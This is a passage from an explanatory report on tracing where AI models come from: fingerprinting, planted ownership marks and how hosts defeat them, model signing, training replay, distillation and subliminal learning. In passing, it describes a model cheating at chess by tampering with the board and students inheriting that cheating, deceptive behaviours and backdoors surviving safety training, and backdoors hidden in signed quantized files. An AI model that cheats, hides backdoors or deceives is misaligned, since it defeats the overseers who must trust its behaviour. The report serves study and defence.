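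Most services sample their answers, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, found that this randomness weakened several text-based methods. They instead collect the suspect model's answers and calculate how probable each token is under the original model and under several unrelated models. A small neural network then classifies the pattern by the model it most resembles. At a 3% false-positive rate, this method detected every derivative of Qwen2.5-7B but only 54% of the derivatives of Llama 3.1-8B. An error rate measured on one family of models may therefore not hold for another.

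Hidden instructions cause similar trouble. A medical chatbot might refuse a coding question that would have helped to identify it. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) therefore write questions suited to the service, then build further prompts from its replies, for example by having each candidate model continue an answer that the service began. Their method picked the right model from 27 candidates 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top five 92.1% of the time. That is useful for narrowing down a list of suspects, but an error rate of about one in five is too high for an accusation.

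### Most alarms in a broad search are false

The meaning of an alarm also depends on how the investigator chose the suspect. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a public site derives from a certain base model. A test catches 90% of derivatives and has a false-positive rate of 1%, which is close to Stemma's reported performance. The probability that a flagged model really is a derivative is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.08.

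In a search of 100,000 models, the test would flag 90 of the 100 derivatives and 999 of the 99,900 unrelated models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be derivatives. If the investigator instead tested a single model that already had a 50% chance of being a derivative, a flag would be correct about 99% of the time.

The output-agreement tester's 90% to 95% precision depends on its benchmarks in the same way. In the benchmark of smaller models, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. Precision would be much lower in a collection where derivatives of the model in question were rare.

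In the example above, if a second, equally accurate test also flagged the model, the probability would rise from 8% to about 89%. But this assumes the tests make mistakes independently. Two tests that compare answers could both wrongly flag the model because the models learned from similar text. A better second test would be the training-order test or a comparison of weights, if either is possible.

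Unusual details can also provide strong evidence of ancestry, as they did with Llama3-V. Its developers, two Stanford students and a third collaborator, released it on 29 May 2024. According to TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they claimed that it took only $500 to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V. Users noticed that Llama3-V's structure and code closely resembled those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, with some variables renamed. It also had the same tokenizer, including special symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined. Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) adds that a GitHub user found the same configuration file in both models.

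China Daily reports that ModelBest, one of MiniCPM's developers, confirmed on 2 June that Llama3-V shared MiniCPM's rare ability to recognise the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. A $500 project is unlikely to have developed that ability independently. Together, the files and this behavioural evidence made a strong case that the team had copied weights, which shared code alone wouldn't have shown. The two students admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They apologised and removed all references to Llama3-V within a week of its release.

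### Services that present one model as another

All these tests assume that the investigator is querying the right model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. They examined three in detail, testing eight models on each.

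They used an existing fingerprinting tool, LLMmap, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers most resembled those of a model other than the one advertised. For example, one service's GPT-4o-mini resembled the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-5 on two services resembled GLM-4-9B.

To estimate the error rate, the team set up three honest services and three that secretly substituted another model. LLMmap had a false-positive rate of 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. At that false-positive rate, 24 cases should produce fewer than one false positive on average, so chance can't explain 11. But six services are a small sample for estimating an error rate, and some of the 11 results are odd. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled the full GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5. A dishonest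 reseller has little reason to supply a more expensive model than the customer paid for, so these may be errors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as supporting evidence, not proof, of which model is running.

Passing the fingerprint test doesn't guarantee that a service performs as well as the official API either. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored only about 37% on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for Google's official API. The cause is unknown.

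An investigator who tests a company's model through a reseller's API may be testing a different model. If the reseller has secretly substituted a derivative of Llama, the investigator might accuse the company of copying Llama when the reseller is responsible. An unrelated substitute could hide real copying by the company. A reseller could also split requests between models or change models between tests.

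It is therefore much safer to query the developer's own service, save the full answers with their dates, and repeat the test on several days. Evidence from a reseller may be impossible to check later, because the service may have closed. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published their results.

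## Marks, signatures and records made before release

Tests of a model's ordinary answers are uncertain evidence about where it came from, because unrelated models can behave alike. A developer can remove much of this uncertainty if, before release, it plants secret responses in the model, signs the model's files, and keeps records of the training run that others can check.

### Secret questions and answers

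A planted mark is usually a question that ordinary users are unlikely to ask, paired with an answer that other models are unlikely to give. The developer fine-tunes the model on several such pairs before releasing it, and later needs only query access to test a suspect service. (Text watermarks are a different technique. They put a pattern in everything a model writes, and the pattern can pass to a student trained on that text.)

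An accuser could cheat by querying a rival's model, finding an unusual answer, and presenting it as a planted mark. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, try to prevent this by letting a hash choose the answers. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". For question qᵢ, the answer's position on the list is

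j = SHA-256(qᵢ ‖ Q ‖ R) mod 256,

where Q is the whole set of questions, R is the list of answers, and ‖ means joining texts end to end. Changing one letter of any question reassigns all ten answers, so the owner can't simply pair a question with an answer that the rival's model already gives.

The owner then trains the model to give the assigned answers. The training examples surround each question with random tokens and vary the system prompt (the instructions a service adds before the user's question). Without this variety, telling the model to talk like a pirate was enough to suppress the marks. The owner also includes ordinary questions paired with the model's original answers, so that its other behaviour changes little.

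A suspect model fails the test if it gives at least two of the ten expected answers. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave an expected answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, the probability of a false positive is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ − 10 × 0.001 × 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. A marked model that gives each answer 90% of the time is caught in more than 99.99% of tests.

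But this error rate is for one honestly chosen set of questions. An accuser who can query the suspect model first could keep trying new sets, and would expect to find one that passes after about 22,000 attempts. The hashes take almost no compute. The paper calls forgery computationally infeasible, but its calculation assumes that the forger must match all ten answers, when the test requires only two. The hash therefore also needs a date, so that the owner can show that the questions existed before the suspect model did.

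The marks survived fine-tuning fairly well. Russinovich and colleagues trained a marked Llama-3-8B on general instructions and then on medical conversations. When the questions were made of random tokens, repeating the test up to six times gave a 99% chance of two correct answers. Natural-sounding questions, which are harder for a host to filter out, needed up to 35 repeats. Repeats also give an unrelated model more chances to match by accident. If each attempt has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a match, 35 repeats raise the false-positive rate to about 4%, so an owner who has to repeat the test this often should demand more than two matches.

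### Why an owner needs many marks

A mark can become useless once it has been used to prove a claim, because other hosts may learn its question and block it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assume in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that each mark works only once. They planted 24,576 marks in Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes could, with little loss in benchmark scores.

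Their marked answers are sensible but uncommon. For example, the marked answer to "What is the official language of Germany?" is "Deutsch" instead of "German". To find such an answer, the owner ranks the model's possible next tokens by probability, skips the top ones that together have 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. Training the model to prefer an already plausible token changes it less than training it to give a random one. The researchers also pulled the weights back towards their original values after every training step.

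If the owner picks from k candidates at random and keeps the choice secret, an unrelated model can give the chosen one at most 1/k of the time on average. Suppose the owner tests M marks and claims the model if more than m of them match. Then

false-positive rate ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

With k = 3 and a requirement of more than 60% matches, the limit is 24% for ten marks but less than one in a million for 100. As with the permutation test for weights, the guarantee comes from the owner's random choices, so it doesn't protect a suspect against an owner who chose the answers dishonestly.

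Most of a model's marks can fail together, even when it has many. When Russinovich and colleagues tested this scheme on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of working marks fell from 100% to below 10% under instructions such as "talk like a pirate". A different training option raised the share to about 90%, but the model no longer followed its system prompt reliably.

An owner can also plant a different set of marks in each licensee's copy to find out which copy leaked. Licensees could compare their copies to find the marks, so Russinovich and colleagues make every pair of copies share at least two marks. For N copies this takes at least N(N − 1) marks, or 380 for 20 licensees.

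### Several contributors to one model

A model that several developers have altered in turn may need a mark from each of them. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, put the marks directly into the weights. Each contributor has a private key, which selects groups of weights and gives each weight in a group a sign φ of +1 or −1. The sum

z = Σ φᵢwᵢ

stores one bit, which is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. To store a 1, the contributor adjusts the weights until z is at least 0.5. Suppose a group has the weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, with signs +, −, + and −. Then z is −0.3. Moving each weight by 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.1, and z becomes 0.5. With a larger group, each weight has to change less.

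A mark has 32 bits, and the contributor stores each bit in several matrices in case later training damages some copies. In the main test, a developer marked a small model, and three more contributors then each fine-tuned it and added their own mark. All four marks remained fully readable, as did all 12 in a separate test with 12 contributors. Reading a mark requires access to the model's weights, and the marks don't show the order in which the contributors worked. Zhang and colleagues tested only models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

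They accept a claim if at least 75% of the 32 bits match. One of 200 trials with wrong keys passed. A random guess would pass about 0.35% of the time, so a dishonest claimant would need to try only a few hundred keys to find one that passes. Longer marks would fix this. The team also tested 512-bit marks, which make a lucky pass practically impossible at the same threshold.

### False claims and who should hold the evidence

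A perfect match on 512 bits is not evidence of a model's origin if the claimant can choose the expected bits after reading them from the model. Any key can be used to extract some sequence of bits from any model, and a claimant could announce that sequence as the mark. Secret questions have the same weakness, since anyone with query access can collect a model's odd answers and claim to have planted them.

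The usual remedy is a commitment. Before release, the owner publishes a hash of the marks, the model and a long random number, which prevents anyone from guessing the contents. In a dispute, the owner reveals the contents to a judge, who recomputes the hash. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, say the judge should check that the marks work on both the owner's model and the suspect's, that the commitment is valid, and that it is older than any commitment from the suspect. They surveyed 16 ownership schemes and noted that most did not mention timestamps.

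A dated commitment isn't enough to prove an accusation. Liu and colleagues showed that a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence in advance that many independent models will match. Their false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested, and against the model behind Amazon's Rekognition image-recognition service. The experiments used image classifiers, so the success rate could differ for language models, but the problem is general, because an accuser who can't fit the marks to one suspect after committing to them can still choose marks in advance that almost any model would match. A judge should therefore also test the marks on unrelated models that the accuser didn't choose.

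*Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on marks for networks that process graphs, recommends a stricter procedure. The owner also commits to the detection method and the threshold, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the suspect model. If no claimant passes, or more than one does, the auditor records the result as inconclusive.

It's less clear who should hold the commitments. *DAWN* (2019), an early marking scheme, has owners publish them and settles disputes in favor of the earliest. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) suggests a notary or a blockchain. *FIT-Print* (2025) relies on a trusted registrar, but says none exists yet and proposes that patent offices or AI regulators take on the role.

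A registrar that stores only hashes needs little trust, because it never sees the marks. It only has to keep accurate dates, which a public log that many people copy could do. The same log could date hashes of the finished weights and the training order, which would prevent the false accusations possible with the permutation and training-order tests. This would take almost no effort and seems worth doing even for developers who plant no marks.

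### Marks against a hostile host

Someone who runs a stolen model as a service controls its weights, incoming prompts and outgoing answers. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that such a host could completely defeat ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful to customers. Earlier tests had mostly covered ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and merging.

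Russinovich and colleagues, who design such marks, accept that none can survive a host that makes the model give the same answer to every question, though such a service would be worthless. In their tests, only two of the ten marks still worked after another model paraphrased every answer, and two is the minimum needed for a claim. They argue that paraphrasing everything is expensive, and that a thief with a good enough paraphrasing model might as well use that model instead of the stolen one.

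*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), accepted at the AAAI-26 conference, assumes that whoever hosts the suspect model is hostile. A registration authority gives the owner a secret encoder that scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to recover the original. In a dispute, a judge sends the suspect model a newly scrambled text and checks whether the answer is close enough to the original. An error-correcting code repairs some deliberate changes to the answer. Xiong and colleagues report that the marks in 12 models survived every attack tested, more than ten in all, including some that reduced earlier schemes' success rate to 0%.

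However, *iSeal* needs a judge and an authority that everyone trusts with the secrets, which is much more trust than a registrar of hashes needs. A host may also find scrambled prompts easy to notice and reject. The false-positive rate depends on how often an unrelated model produces similar enough text, not on the one in 16³² chance that two owners get the same key.

Other designers have stopped using fixed questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that its marks survived every test, including paraphrasing, while two older schemes mostly failed after fine-tuning on French conversations. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes training a model to organise its conclusions in particular ways on one subject. The owner asks new, ordinary questions on that subject and looks for the pattern across many answers, so there is no single question for a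 host to learn and block.

The newer schemes do better than the older ones in their designers' tests, but designers are unlikely to think of every attack on their own work. Some schemes also assume that the host knows little about the mark. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) assumes that the host may know the model contains a mark but not what form it takes, whereas Chain & Hash assumes that the host knows the whole method. For now, a match with a properly committed mark is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of a match is only weak evidence that no copying took place.

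### What a signature covers

Planted marks are for recognising altered copies, whereas a digital signature lets a user check that nobody has altered the files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. The publisher lists the hash of every file, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list with a private key. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

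The chip company NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically when developers upload them. Checking signatures seems to be less common than signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to enforce the checks manually when their servers download a model.

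*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. A publisher can vouch that these are the files it released (an integrity claim), that it made the model by a certain process from certain inputs (a provenance claim), or that some other fact about the model is true, such as its score on a benchmark (a property claim). In each case, the signature identifies who made the claim. A user can check an integrity claim by recomputing the hashes, but a provenance claim may be false even if the signature is valid. If one turns out to be false, CoSAI's remedy is for users to trust that publisher less.

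A signature therefore does little against copying. Someone could download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tune it, rename it and sign it as their own, and the signature would be valid. Signing does prevent people from passing off their own models as Alibaba's, but it offers no protection if someone tampered with the model before the developer signed it. Google (2025) says that its approach to signing assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure.

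Users often run a quantized version made by someone else, which the original signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai point out that a third party can slip a backdoor into the quantized file and still sign it validly. They propose that the third party sign a list of everything that went into the file: the hash of the source weights, the quantization recipe, the calibration data and the software environment. Anyone could then repeat the conversion and compare hashes. One compiler setting made the output identical on all the machines they tested, but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.06%. Matching hashes verify only the conversion. If the source weights already contained a backdoor, an honest conversion would probably preserve it.

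### Bills of materials and model cards

A bill of materials for an AI model lists the model's components, such as base models, datasets and licences, in a format that software can read. The G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies agreed on minimum contents for these lists in May 2026, according to a notice from the French agency, ANSSI, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The guidance is voluntary, as Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes. In it, the agencies say that a list is "not sufficient" by itself to make the supply chain more secure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*.

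For public models, much of this information has to come from model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models. Many cards omit the facts that matter most for tracing origin. Of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% had a base model listed in their metadata and 7.1% had their training datasets listed, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). Some of the models with no base model listed will not have had one.

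In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the required structure, but information such as limitations and environmental impact was often thin or missing. The tool can only reorganise what developers have published, so if a copier leaves out the base model, it will be missing from the bill too.

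Promises of transparency haven't clearly improved developers' documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector use, scored the documentation of 39 models. Developers that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI averaged 45% on training and data, compared with 51% for those that hadn't. The difference may only reflect a larger share of open-weight models among the non-signatories.

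### Replaying a training run

Verifying how a developer made a model requires repeating at least part of the work. This takes fairly little compute for quantization but a great deal for training. A verifier can check only samples of the training run, an idea that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues called "proof of learning" in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data, settings and random seeds used between them. The verifier picks some of the intervals, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the recorded steps, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier should also regenerate the starting weights from their seed to confirm that training began from random numbers.

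The amount of computation needed depends mainly on how much of the run the verifier repeats. Repeating 1% of the three-month run that Upstage planned for Solar Open would occupy all 480 processors for about 22 hours. The verifier also needs a lot of storage, because each checkpoint must include the weights and the two running averages that a typical training method keeps for each weight. At four bytes per number, one checkpoint of a model as large as Solar Open takes up about 1.2 terabytes. Saving 154 checkpoints, as Pythia's developers did, would take about 190 terabytes.

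If a dishonest developer faked m of the N intervals, and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is about

1 − (1 − m/N)ⁿ.

If half the intervals are fake, five random checks catch the developer 97% of the time. But a copier may need only one fake interval, in which the weights jump from random numbers to someone else's finished model. With 153 intervals, 15 random checks would find it only about one time in ten. Because such a jump would be unusually large, the verifier should always check the intervals in which the weights changed most. The copier could make the jump less obvious by spreading it over many intervals, but random checks would then be more likely to find a fake one.

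Rounding makes the comparison harder, because repeating the same training on different hardware may not reproduce the saved checkpoint exactly. The verifier has to allow some difference, and a cheat can try to hide changes within that allowance. Saving checkpoints more often gives the differences less time to grow but requires more storage. If developers make their training exactly repeatable, as Donaghy and colleagues did for OPEN-1B, the verifier can require every bit to match.

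Checkpoints, such as those Upstage disclosed, are more convincing evidence if the developer published a hash of each one when saving it, because the developer couldn't then have invented the whole series after an accusation.

Even a perfect replay shows only that the recorded data and procedure produced these weights. It would not reveal whether a stolen model had written the training text. A developer could also prove the origin of one model and sell access to another, and customers with only query access could not directly check that the service runs the verified weights. Verification also requires the weights and at least some of the training data, which most closed developers would share only with an auditor they trusted, if at all.

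### Hardware attestation

Special hardware can reduce the need for replays. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can sign a record of which program ran on which inputs. The verifier then checks a signature and some hashes, which takes very little computation, but the verifier has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

Erfan and colleagues describe several schemes that produce such evidence. Atlas combines protected hardware with public logs to record a model's history. AICert ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model to a hardware-signed proof. A related scheme, AIBoMGen, creates a signed bill of materials during training instead of reconstructing one afterwards from a model card.

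Attestation covers only what happened inside the protected hardware. The hash of a dataset shows that the developer used a particular file, but not who or what wrote the text in it. A developer could also start an attested fine-tuning run from a stolen checkpoint. The hardware would correctly record the checkpoint's hash, but if the thief had changed even one weight beforehand, that hash would not match any hash in the original owner's records.

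## What passes from one model to another: abilities, safeguards and hidden traits

A complete and verified history of a model doesn't show how much the model gained from each of its sources. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained four small models on the answers of three larger ones, using two sets of prompts. Of the 24 resulting models, 19 did better than the models they had started from, and the other five apparently learned nothing useful from the larger models' answers.

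### Measuring a gain

Capability transfer is what a model can do, less what it could have done without the source in question. For a score S on some test,

transfer = S(with the source) − S(without the source),

with the starting weights, prompts, training method and amount of training kept the same. The second score belongs to a model that usually doesn't exist, so someone has to train it.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether one model could pass letter-counting ability to another through unrelated answers. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B counted the letters in a phrase correctly 27.3% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned a copy until it reached 97.6%, had it answer ordinary instructions, and removed everything about letters or spelling. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on 11,000 of these answers, scored 44.1%. A control copy,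 trained the same way on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%, so the transfer was 17.5 percentage points.

Most studies of models trained on another model's answers report only the scores before and after training, which can greatly overstate what the teacher model contributed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) gives scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and for the student model DeepSeek made by training it on answers from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the score rose from 51.7% to 84.9%. But Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, which predates R1, scored 74.7%, so R1's answers added only about 10 points to what Alibaba had achieved without them. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, Alibaba's version scored 12.0% and the R1 student 28.7%, and nearly all of the student's gain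 remains after the same comparison. The size of a teacher's contribution therefore depends on the test and on what the developer would have done otherwise.

*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a student model that matches its teacher on the main test has also kept the teacher's other relevant abilities. A student could, for example, match its teacher at mathematics but refuse far fewer dangerous requests.

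### What survives fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts with all of its base model's abilities, and how much of them it keeps depends partly on the fine-tuning method. LoRA tends to preserve more of the old abilities than full fine-tuning but often learns the new task less well, according to earlier work cited in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026).

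NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights and some from its own. To look for lasting resemblance, Chang and colleagues searched a catalogue of 1,159 models for the 100 that behaved most like each Nemotron. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the catalogue, but 28.1% of the matches for the Qwen-based Nemotrons and 3.9% of those for the Llama-based ones. The base model's influence evidently survived NVIDIA's own training. Qwen models also made up 20.4% of the matches for the Nemotrons built from NVIDIA's own weights. This might reflect NVIDIA's use of text written by Qwen models, though similar architectures or other shared data could have the same effect.

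Further training doesn't reliably remove a behaviour planted on purpose. In 2020 Kurita and colleagues altered pretrained weights so that backdoors survived later fine-tuning. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues found that deliberately trained deceptive behaviours could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. Chang and colleagues cite both studies but caution that they don't show that every trait survives every kind of training.

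Safety training is much easier to lose, even when nobody is trying to remove it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it became misaligned on subjects unrelated to code. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a milder effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The model originally refused to name a favourite politician about 20% to 25% of the time, but it refused less often after training on number sequences from a model instructed to love a particular politician.

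The difference probably comes from what the new training data contains. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so training on ordinary data rarely corrects it, but refusals conflict directly with examples of the model doing what the user asks. Good safety results for a base model are therefore weak evidence that models derived from it are safe.

### How distillation works

A developer can distill a teacher model using only its written answers, after discarding the bad ones. If the teacher is a reasoning model, the developer may also be able to collect its reasoning traces, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. A trace can contain thousands of tokens of working for a problem whose answer is a single number. Some providers hide these traces. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's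 because it feared distillation.

The most informative material is the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, which commercial APIs generally don't provide. Minimising the word-level loss given earlier is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's distribution q and the student's distribution p,

D(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) log(q(v) / p(v)),

averaged over all positions in the text. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.7 × log(1.4) + 0.3 × log(0.6), or about 0.08, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match.

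In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each position. The student then gets corrections in situations that its own mistakes have led to, which may never occur in the teacher's writing. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a version with the divergence reversed:

L = (1/N) Σₜ D(p ‖ q),

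where N is the number of tokens. The reversed form mainly penalises a student for writing tokens that the teacher considers unlikely. Developers can save storage by keeping only the teacher's top few tokens at each position.

A high score on CKA, the measure REEF uses to compare models' internal activity, is poor evidence that one model has acquired another's abilities. In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026), student models recovered their teacher's abilities when trained to match its outputs, but not when trained only to match its internal activity, even as their CKA scores approached 1. The experiment left out the correct answers, so any ability had to come from the teacher.

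### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, distillation from commercial models looked much less useful than it does now. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and Wallace (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. These models copied ChatGPT's style well enough to mislead human raters, but closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data barely covered. They concluded that developers would do better to build stronger base models.

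The results were very different when DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen models on about 800,000 samples from R1 in 2025. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) takes that sample count from the model cards. The scores below come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

| Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 5.7% | 22.3% |
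| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 8.7% | 39.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 64.3% | 94.1% |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, but the gains are too large and consistent to be noise.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a comparison that comes closer to showing how a student would perform without its teacher's answers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by large-scale reinforcement learning, without R1's answers. A model of the same size trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 and did better on every benchmark in the comparison. Training on R1's answers therefore improved performance more than that amount of reinforcement learning did.

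These results don't really contradict Gudibande and Wallace, whose negative finding was about tasks that the training data barely covered. DeepSeek's student models were trained on a great deal of reasoning and then tested on reasoning. They also started from stronger base models, as the 2023 paper recommended. Developers also use more data now. Interconnects mentions a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens for the open model Olmo 3, more than 100 times the largest set in the 2023 experiments.

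Some of the gain may be ability that the student already had. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes s1-32B, a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. A thousand solutions can't teach much mathematics, so the traces probably taught the model mainly to reason at length using what it had already learned. This still counts as transfer if the model wouldn't otherwise have used the ability, but many other teachers could have had the same effect.

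### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that no reader would notice in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, and it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. A control student trained on an unprompted model's numbers did not. Cloud and colleagues also found that misaligned behaviour could pass to a student this way, and that the effect occurred with computer code and written reasoning.

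The signal can be very hard to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving model's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. But in another of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers with a Trump-loving teacher's numbers, compared with 0.06% with the control numbers.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that skills, backdoors and cheating can pass this way, as well as preferences. In their letter-counting experiment, restricting the LoRA adapters to the attention layers of both models raised the student's score from 44.1% to 59.8%. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts, and never for male names. Ordinary sampled numbers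 also passed on the backdoor, but it was weaker and required 50 times as much data. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the board or the program. After training on numbers, its students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Their hardest test was a task the student couldn't do at all, predicting the outputs of a small network with random weights. A student trained on the teacher's word lists and ordinary answers learned to give four numbers in the right format every time, but its predictions were no better than always giving the average. The student learned part of the task only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities. Its predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

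### Why the starting point matters

The theory behind subliminal learning starts with a teacher and a student that have the same weights, θ₀. Training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For some input, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

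Δ = ηJᵀJδ.

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which can't be negative. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, with δ = (0.3, 0.1) and J = (1, 2). The outputs differ by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student's weights move by (0.05, 0.1), and the overlap is 0.025.

The input can be anything, including random numbers. If δ came from one small step that improved the teacher at some task, the student's step will also improve the student at that task, or at least not make it worse. If the student had started from different weights, most of the difference in outputs would come from those weights, and matching the teacher would no longer have to move the student in the direction of δ.

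*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the idea on a network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed from each training step any part that would have improved digit reading, the student still matched the extra outputs, but its accuracy fell to 10%.

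The proof covers only small movements near the shared start, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will keep copying the teacher over a long training run. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps. It also explains that noise works better than real images in the digit experiment because noise affects the network's internal features more broadly.

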